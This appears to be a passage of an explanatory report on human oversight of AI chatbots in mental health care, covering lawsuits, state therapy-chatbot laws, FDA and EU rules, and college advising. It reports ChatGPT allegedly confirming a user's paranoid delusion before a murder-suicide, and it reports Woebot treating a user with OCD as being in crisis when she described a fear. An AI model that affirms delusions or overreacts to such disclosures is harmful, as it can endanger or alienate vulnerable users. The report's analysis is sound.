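The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, allege that at about 2:10 a.m. on March 30, 23 days before his death, he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life and that it alerted no one. His mother said she was asleep in the same house, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). A staff member who read the conversation a week later would have had 16 days to reach his family, if OpenAI had a way to contact them.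 His parents sued OpenAI in October 2026, and their suit is likely to join the coordinated cases in California.

Families in these cases often ask why nobody warned them. In November 2026, OpenAI told a federal court in California that it shouldn't be held to therapists' duty to warn about a patient's credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). Those suits concern a mass shooting, not a suicide, but the argument affects the role of human reviewers. If a duty to warn began only when an employee read a threat, a company could avoid the duty by not having employees read conversations.

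### How much one case can prove

One well-documented case disproves the claim that a failure can't happen. Fitzsimmons-Craft's team designed Tessa so that it couldn't depart from its intended behavior, but it did. A chat log also shows the order of events, such as whether the delusion came before or after the chatbot's agreement. A trial that reports average symptoms doesn't show that order, and a simulated patient can't act on the advice.

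Case reports and lawsuits can't show how often chatbots harm people, however many there are. Lawsuits come from people who survived, or from families who found the logs, suspected the chatbot and hired a lawyer. Many others may have been harmed without anyone making the connection. CBS News quotes researchers at Binghamton University who point out that when a chatbot's advice causes harm, "no record exists outside the platform". Lawsuits also don't show how many people had similar conversations and were fine.

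It is also hard to tell from these cases whether a chatbot caused a death. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, which is roughly the worldwide rate, and ChatGPT has no effect on it. Among 900 million users, about 90,000 would still die by suicide each year, and some of them would have talked to ChatGPT shortly beforehand. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the rate by 1%, there would be 900 more or 900 fewer deaths a year. The 900 people saved by a lower rate would probably never know it, and with either rate there would be tragic chat logs and grieving families with good reason to sue.

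A chat log is stronger evidence that a chatbot contributed to a death if the person did something specific it had suggested, or had been about to seek help and changed his mind after its reply. The log is weaker evidence if he had been in danger for years and the chatbot said little of importance. But OpenAI's point about Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts doesn't settle the matter, because a bad reply may do the most harm to people who are already vulnerable. The court would have to ask whether Raine would have lived if ChatGPT had answered differently, which neither side can observe.

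Some early rulings decide less than they appear to. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his estate's suit. OpenAI had argued that it duplicated a state-court suit over his mother's death, and the judge decided only that the two suits differed enough for both to continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026).

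A clinical case report, in which a doctor describes a patient she has examined, can be better evidence than a legal complaint on some points. The doctor can confirm a diagnosis, check for other causes such as drugs or lack of sleep, and report whether the patient improved after he stopped using the chatbot. But the report still describes only one patient, whom the doctor chose because the case was unusual.

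None of these suits is about college advice. A student who misses out on a grant because of a wrong deadline may never learn that the chatbot was at fault, so the absence of lawsuits is weak evidence of how often AI college advisors make mistakes.

### An account of help from Woebot

People who benefit from a chatbot have no reason to sue, so the public mostly learns about their experiences through interviews. Lilly Payne told KQED that she turned to Woebot during the pandemic, after giving up on an arts career in New York and moving back to her childhood home in Kentucky. She felt isolated and worried that she was annoying people when she asked for support. Woebot was available at any hour and helped her talk through everyday anxieties. She said that carrying it on her phone made her feel "a little more in control".

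Payne's account is good evidence that a chatbot can comfort someone who is reluctant to ask a friend. We can't tell from it whether Woebot made her better, because nobody measured her symptoms and she might have recovered anyway as the pandemic eased or her life became more settled. Journalists also choose whom to interview, just as lawyers choose whom to represent. KQED now employs Payne, though it didn't when she used Woebot. Someone who rejects the Lines case because it is one man's story can't consistently accept hers as proof that chatbots work.

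Payne also describes a failure. She has obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and was afraid she might one day think about killing herself, although she didn't want to die. When she typed the word "suicide", Woebot treated her as if she were in immediate danger and offered crisis resources. She thinks this could have made things worse if she hadn't already been through therapy. Alison Darcy, Woebot's founder, replied that Woebot wasn't intended for people with OCD or as a crisis service.

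A clinician who received that alert could have asked Payne two or three questions and learned that she was describing a fear. Payne also liked being able to go back to Woebot for reassurance again and again without bothering her friends. Her own therapist might have noticed this, since therapists who treat OCD usually try to reduce reassurance-seeking because the relief is brief and strengthens the urge to ask again. Some of what felt like help to Payne could therefore have been keeping her disorder going, and neither she nor someone reading one message at a time would necessarily have seen it.

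Payne eventually tired of chatting on her phone and relied only on a therapist. "A huge part of therapy is knowing that there's someone there to catch you," she said.

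## What laws and regulators require of a human in the process

Several US states have passed laws about who or what may answer patients. Some let only licensed humans deliver therapy. Others forbid presenting a chatbot as a professional, or require its operator to tell users that it is a machine and to have a plan for crises. The federal government can also treat a therapy chatbot as a medical device that needs authorization. Only the laws that reserve therapy for licensed humans keep a chatbot from treating patients alone, and many of those laws don't cover ChatGPT.

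### What Illinois forbids and what it allows

In 2025, Illinois passed one of the strictest laws, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*. It prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, with or without AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

The law also bars therapists from letting AI "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication", make therapeutic decisions on its own or "detect emotions or mental states". Therapeutic communication includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. Therapists can delegate some tasks to AI, mostly paperwork such as scheduling, billing, keeping notes and finding referrals. They remain responsible for all of it, and they need the patient's written consent before AI helps with a recorded session.

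A clinic in Illinois would break the law if its chatbot directly answered the Sunday night message from the patient who doesn't see the point of carrying on, even if the reply were excellent.

Illinois law might forbid therapists from sending patients AI-drafted therapy messages, even if they review and approve them first. Therapists there may use AI only for tasks that don't involve therapeutic communication, and drafting an answer to a despairing patient seems to involve it. But the law also implies that AI may generate "therapeutic recommendations" if the therapist reviews and approves them, and a clinic could argue that an approved draft is one of those.

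The ban on detecting mental states arguably covers software that warns staff when a patient may be suicidal. A therapist in Illinois who ran such software on her patients' messages might be breaking the law by using the kind of safeguard that Ash and Sona rely on.

Illinois's ban also has no exception for research, so a university there might not be able to repeat the Therabot trial. A 2026 bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposes a limited exemption for clinical research. Without an exemption, the state will have to rely on trials from elsewhere to learn whether its ban is still a good idea.

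### How many states ban therapy chatbots

Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) gives the same seven and explains that the bans mostly rely on states' power to license therapists. But the laws forbid different things:

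| State | What a company may not do | What the law bans |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Offer therapy that no licensed professional conducts | The service |
| Maine | Offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it | The service |
| Rhode Island | Offer therapy that no licensed professional conducts | The service |
| Vermont | Offer mental health services that no professional provides | The service |
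| Nevada | Offer AI specifically programmed to give mental health care, or claim that AI can give it | The service and the claim |
| Colorado | Claim that AI provides psychotherapy or is equivalent to a licensed therapist | The claim |
| Tennessee | Claim that AI can act as a qualified mental health professional | The claim |

Five of the seven states ban the service. Tennessee only prohibits developers from advertising that their system "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional" (LexBlog, 2026). A company can comply by changing its advertising, although the law does let private individuals sue. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports a similar law in Idaho, and Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* reports one in Nebraska. If Tennessee belongs on the list, these two states do too, which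 would make nine. In July 2026, Quartz (2026) counted only four states with a law designed for these chatbots.

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) mainly limits what companies can claim about chatbots. A company may not suggest, for example, that a chatbot keeps conversations confidential the way a therapist must. Becker's Behavioral Health writes that the law prohibits AI therapy chatbots, which makes Colorado's entry the most misleading.

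The stricter part of Colorado's law applies to therapists. AI may talk therapeutically with a therapist's clients only while the therapist takes part in real time, and reading the conversation afterwards doesn't count. A therapist who approves drafts during a live chat could probably meet this standard, but a therapist who reviews a queue later or a clinic that relies on after-the-fact monitoring could not.

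The amended bill for the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) lets AI talk directly with a therapist's patient if the therapist and patient have an established relationship and the patient consents. The therapist must provide "reasonable therapeutic oversight" but isn't responsible for the software's design or output.

A therapist who wants to give her patients a chatbot to use late at night can't do so in Illinois. In Colorado, she would have to be online too. In Rhode Island, she could give them one to use between sessions, much as the English therapy groups did with Limbic Care.

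The Rhode Island bill also covers patients who use a chatbot on their own initiative. A therapist may discuss this use with them, and must explain the risks and step in if they are in danger. That could help with patients who tell ChatGPT things they hide from their therapist, but only if they tell the therapist they use it.

The bans also differ in their exceptions. The Vermont Legislature's *No. 156* (2026) exempts approved research. Maine exempts research and tools that federal health agencies have authorized, according to the law firm Orrick. Rhode Island's bill exempts research and tools that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared.

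### Why ChatGPT mostly escapes

According to an article in Newsday, many of these laws don't cover general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT because nobody explicitly markets them as therapy. In the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), for example, the ban on offering the service covers only AI that is "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional care if a person did it. OpenAI built ChatGPT for many purposes, so the ban probably doesn't cover it. If a startup instructed the same model to act as a therapist and sold it as an app, the ban would probably apply. A patient who types those instructions into ChatGPT gets a very similar chatbot, but no company has programmed it for therapy. Nevada's ban on claims applies to every AI system, including ChatGPT, but OpenAI can comply by not presenting ChatGPT as a provider of mental health care.

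Illinois exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. The exemption was presumably meant for books and worksheets, but a chatbot's maker could try to use it too. That gives companies an incentive to remove the word "therapy" from their websites and call the same chatbot a wellness coach.

Lynn Currier, who directs the Vermont chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, wants to stop companies from offering wellness products that end up diagnosing people, according to VTDigger's *What's AI's place in mental health care?* (2026). She argues that such products should be judged by what they do, whatever companies call them.

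Colorado partly accepts the wellness label. Its law exempts coaching, journaling, mood monitoring and even safety planning, as long as the tool doesn't diagnose or treat a disorder and clearly discloses that it can't replace clinical care. A generative chatbot may diagnose one user and not the next, so a regulator can't tell from a website whether it keeps to those limits. Someone would have to test the chatbot, as Pennsylvania's investigator did with Emilie, and preferably more than once.

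Utah's definition suits this problem better. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) cover a chatbot that holds therapy-like conversations if its supplier presents it as help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe it can help with one. A company therefore can't avoid the law just by leaving out the word "therapy". It is debatable whether a reasonable person would believe ChatGPT can help with a mental health condition, but the surveys suggest that many people do.

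### Utah's alternative to a ban

Utah allows therapy chatbots to answer patients directly, but the chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the first use, whenever the user asks, and at the start of a conversation after a week's absence. A patient who talks to it every night might see the notice only once. The supplier may not sell what users write or use it to choose advertisements for other products. Fines go up to $2,500 per violation, compared with $15,000 in Nevada.

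The more interesting part of the law is optional. If Utah accuses a supplier of practicing without a license, the supplier has a defense if it wrote a safety policy, filed it with the state and followed it. The policy must describe, among other things:

- how licensed therapists take part in developing and reviewing the chatbot
- how the supplier tests it before release and regularly afterwards
- how users can report harmful conversations
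- how the service responds in real time when someone is in immediate physical danger

Utah's law doesn't require anyone to approve individual messages. It mostly asks for human work before release and at intervals afterwards, which costs far less than approving every message and can catch the repeated mistakes that matter most at scale. The law doesn't specify the form of the real-time response, so it could be a clinician's phone call or an automatic helpline number.

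The tests are supposed to ensure that the chatbot poses "no greater risk to a user than that posed to an individual in therapy". That is a sensible goal, but a supplier would find it very hard to prove it had met it. Suppose therapy with a human seriously harms 1 patient in 1,000. By the rule of three, a supplier would need about 3,000 users without a single case of serious harm to show that its chatbot was no worse. Only 106 people were assigned to Therabot. Utah law also doesn't require the state to check or approve the policy when the supplier files it, so the defense may depend more on the quality of the paperwork than on evidence that the chatbot is safe.

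The law also has a gap, because it defines generative AI partly by its "limited or no human oversight". A service in which therapists closely reviewed every reply might not count as a mental health chatbot, and then even the rules on advertising and disclosure would not apply to it.

An earlier agreement covering a mental health chatbot for students helped shape Utah's law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*. The state made the agreement under a program that relaxes rules for companies while regulators monitor them.

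### Disclosure and crisis protocols

Other states regulate companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance and often for comfort. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that a growing number of states have acted out of concern that warnings and crisis protocols were inadequate. It also warns that companies that license someone else's chatbot may have little control over what it can do. The eating disorder association NEDA had this problem with its chatbot, Tessa.

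New York requires chatbots to tell users that they aren't human, detect possible self-harm and refer users to crisis hotlines and other help, according to the Missoula Current. Rhode Island's separate companion law will require self-harm protocols, repeated notices and yearly reports to the attorney general starting in July 2027, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026).

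Software alone could meet most of these requirements, because it can display a notice or a phone number without any employee knowing that a user is in danger. The audit of Ash showed that such software can work well, but displaying a helpline number doesn't help users who won't call it.

BillTrack50 (2026) describes a second Colorado law, signed in May 2026, that requires operators to report each year on their crisis protocols and safeguards, and requires the attorney general to publish the data. These reports may be more valuable than the notices. They would be of little use if they only confirmed that a protocol exists, but if they include how many alerts a service raised and how many people its staff reached, researchers could compare services that now publish nothing.

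### Authorization as a medical device

The FDA regulates software as a medical device, generally when its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. A device can reach patients without a doctor approving everything it does if the maker has shown that it is safe and effective enough. In principle, evidence gathered before release could replace a human reviewer.

In November 2025 the FDA held an advisory committee meeting on generative AI products for mental health. National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026) reports that the agency warned of chatbots that fail to detect suicidal thoughts, misread symptoms or draw users into unhealthy attachments. The committee discussed which products need authorization, what clinical evidence their makers should provide and how to monitor software that changes after release. Monitoring after release is essential because trials are too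 small to measure rare harm and a product can change after its trial, as Tessa did.

The FDA had not authorized any generative AI device for mental health when the committee met. As of July 2026, the agency's guidance still had nothing definitive on generative AI, according to the National Law Review. The article says some AI-based mental health products have FDA authorization, but it doesn't name any or identify them as generative.

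Many companies avoid FDA review by calling their products "general wellness" tools. This saves them the cost of trials, but they give up the trust that comes with passing a serious review. The label can also help them under state law. Colorado exempts only tools that do not diagnose or treat mental health disorders, so an unauthorized journaling app could qualify, while a chatbot that the FDA authorized to treat depression would seem not to.

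### Federal pressure and rules in Europe

President Trump has criticized state-by-state AI regulation for holding back innovation and signed an executive order on AI in December 2025, the Missoula Current reports. In March 2026 the White House published a policy framework that urges Congress to broadly override state AI rules and avoid a "fragmented patchwork". The framework doesn't mention mental health directly. It would let states keep enforcing their general child protection laws, and it supports requiring AI services to reduce the risk of self-harm if minors are likely to use them.

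The framework is a request to Congress, so it doesn't cancel any state law. The bans may also be harder to override than other AI laws, because states have long decided who may practice therapy and most of the bans rely on that power. Illinois' ban, for example, covers humans as well as software, so it is only partly a law about AI.

The licensing approach would be hard to apply in the United Kingdom, where the law doesn't restrict the titles "psychotherapist" and "counsellor". Because unlicensed people can offer therapy there, the country can't simply extend a licensing law to chatbots. Software can count as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness, so British regulation depends heavily on what a company claims its product is for.

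The European Union also regulates medical software, and its AI Act adds two kinds of rules. Developers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment counts as "high-risk", and once the rules for high-risk systems apply, humans will have to be able to oversee and override them. The Act specifically mentions that overseers should be aware of automation bias. But it doesn't require a person to approve each reply, so a therapy chatbot could comply while answering patients directly, if its staff could monitor it and shut it off.

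### Do bans protect patients?

The best case for a ban starts from the rules for human therapists. States already forbid unlicensed people to offer therapy, without waiting for proof that they have hurt someone. Patients in distress can't easily judge the help they get, and a bad mistake may kill them. Licensed therapists are trained and answer to a professional board, but a chatbot has no license that a board could revoke. On this view, a company that wants its chatbot to treat patients should first have to justify an exception.

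Professional groups make much the same case. In *AI regulation in Nevada*, the Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers complains of platforms that offered "therapy" without credentials, oversight or accountability. The chapter led the campaign for the law, and its members have an interest in not competing with free software, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

A weakness in the argument is that a license measures competence only indirectly. States rely on training and exams because they can't watch a therapist handle a thousand suicidal patients before letting her practice, but they can test a chatbot on that many simulated patients. A state could therefore demand test results instead of a license, which is roughly what Utah is trying to do. But the tests would have to predict what happens to real patients, and nobody has yet shown that they do.

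Opponents also argue that bans leave people with less help. *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, warns that Nevada could deny its residents a safe and effective new treatment. Pluribus News' *Can a chatbot be your therapist?* reports the related argument that chatbots can help where there are too few therapists. The trials give this some support for mild depression over a few weeks, but they provide little evidence about safety without staff nearby.

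A more serious objection is that a ban may push people from purpose-built chatbots to general-purpose ones. Someone who loses a therapy app can open ChatGPT instead. Suppose an app has 10,000 users, 20 of them have a suicidal crisis, and the app handles 10% of crises badly, or two. If a ban closes the app and half of its users switch to a general-purpose chatbot that handles 20% of crises badly, ten of the crises happen there and two still go badly. The ban prevents no bad replies, and the other 5,000 users lose an app that may have been helping them.

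The ban would look much better if the general-purpose chatbot handled only 5% of crises badly, because the expected number of bad replies would fall from two to 0.5. In tests by Liao and colleagues, the therapist character on Character.AI did far worse than GPT-5.5 or Claude, so moving a patient from that character to either of them would probably make him safer. Moving him from a service like Sona, whose clinicians call people, could leave him worse off even if the new chatbot wrote better replies.

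There is little data on which of these possibilities is right. Some app makers have blocked users in states with bans, and others have changed nothing while they wait for the law to become clearer, according to Newsday. Nobody seems to have followed the blocked users to see whether they found a therapist, switched to ChatGPT or gave up. The companies could ask them. Researchers could also survey people with depression in Illinois and in a neighboring state without a ban about where they get help. That would show whether people switched, but not whether they were better off.

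The ban's supporters could fairly reply that the switching problem is a reason to regulate ChatGPT too. But such a law would have to separate therapy from ordinary conversation. Either ChatGPT would have to stop answering when a user said she felt lonely, or a regulator would have to decide how much comfort a chatbot may give. A psychologist in the Brown University study pointed out that being turned away could itself feel like rejection.

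### College advice

None of these laws requires a human to give or approve college advice. States can't copy the licensing approach here because private college consultants generally don't need a license. An untrained person or a company with a chatbot can sell advice about applications.

The US Department of Education encourages the use of AI for advising. Its July 2025 guidance on AI allows schools to spend federal grants on AI for college and career advising. It also says that AI should support educators and advisors, not replace them. This principle covers how schools spend grant money. It doesn't require an advisor to read each reply, and it doesn't apply to a student who asks ChatGPT at home.

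The EU's high-risk rules cover some uses of AI in education, but ordinary college advice isn't clearly one of them. They cover systems that decide who gets admitted, evaluate what students have learned, assess what level of education a person should receive, or watch for cheating in exams. A chatbot that answers a question about a deadline does none of these things, but one that assesses a student's record and tells her which level of education suits her might be covered. The rules therefore apply more clearly to a system that rejects a student than to a chatbot that advises her not to apply, even though both can keep her out of the college.

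The closest American rule is Nevada's, which bars public schools from using AI to perform the duties of counselors, psychologists and social workers that relate to students' mental health. The Nevada Legislature also told the state's education department to write a policy on how these employees may use AI. The same counselors often help with college applications, but the ban doesn't cover that work, so a Nevada high school could let a chatbot tell students the FAFSA deadline without anyone checking it.

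But if a student asks the same chatbot, "What if I'm not good enough for college?" and it reassures her, it may be doing work that Nevada reserves for humans. The school could program it to pass such questions to a counselor, but the software would first have to detect that she was upset. Quartz reads the law as forbidding school staff from asking AI whether a student's words show that she is in crisis. If that reading is right, the state's policy may have to allow automatic alerts before the school's chatbot can send her to a person.
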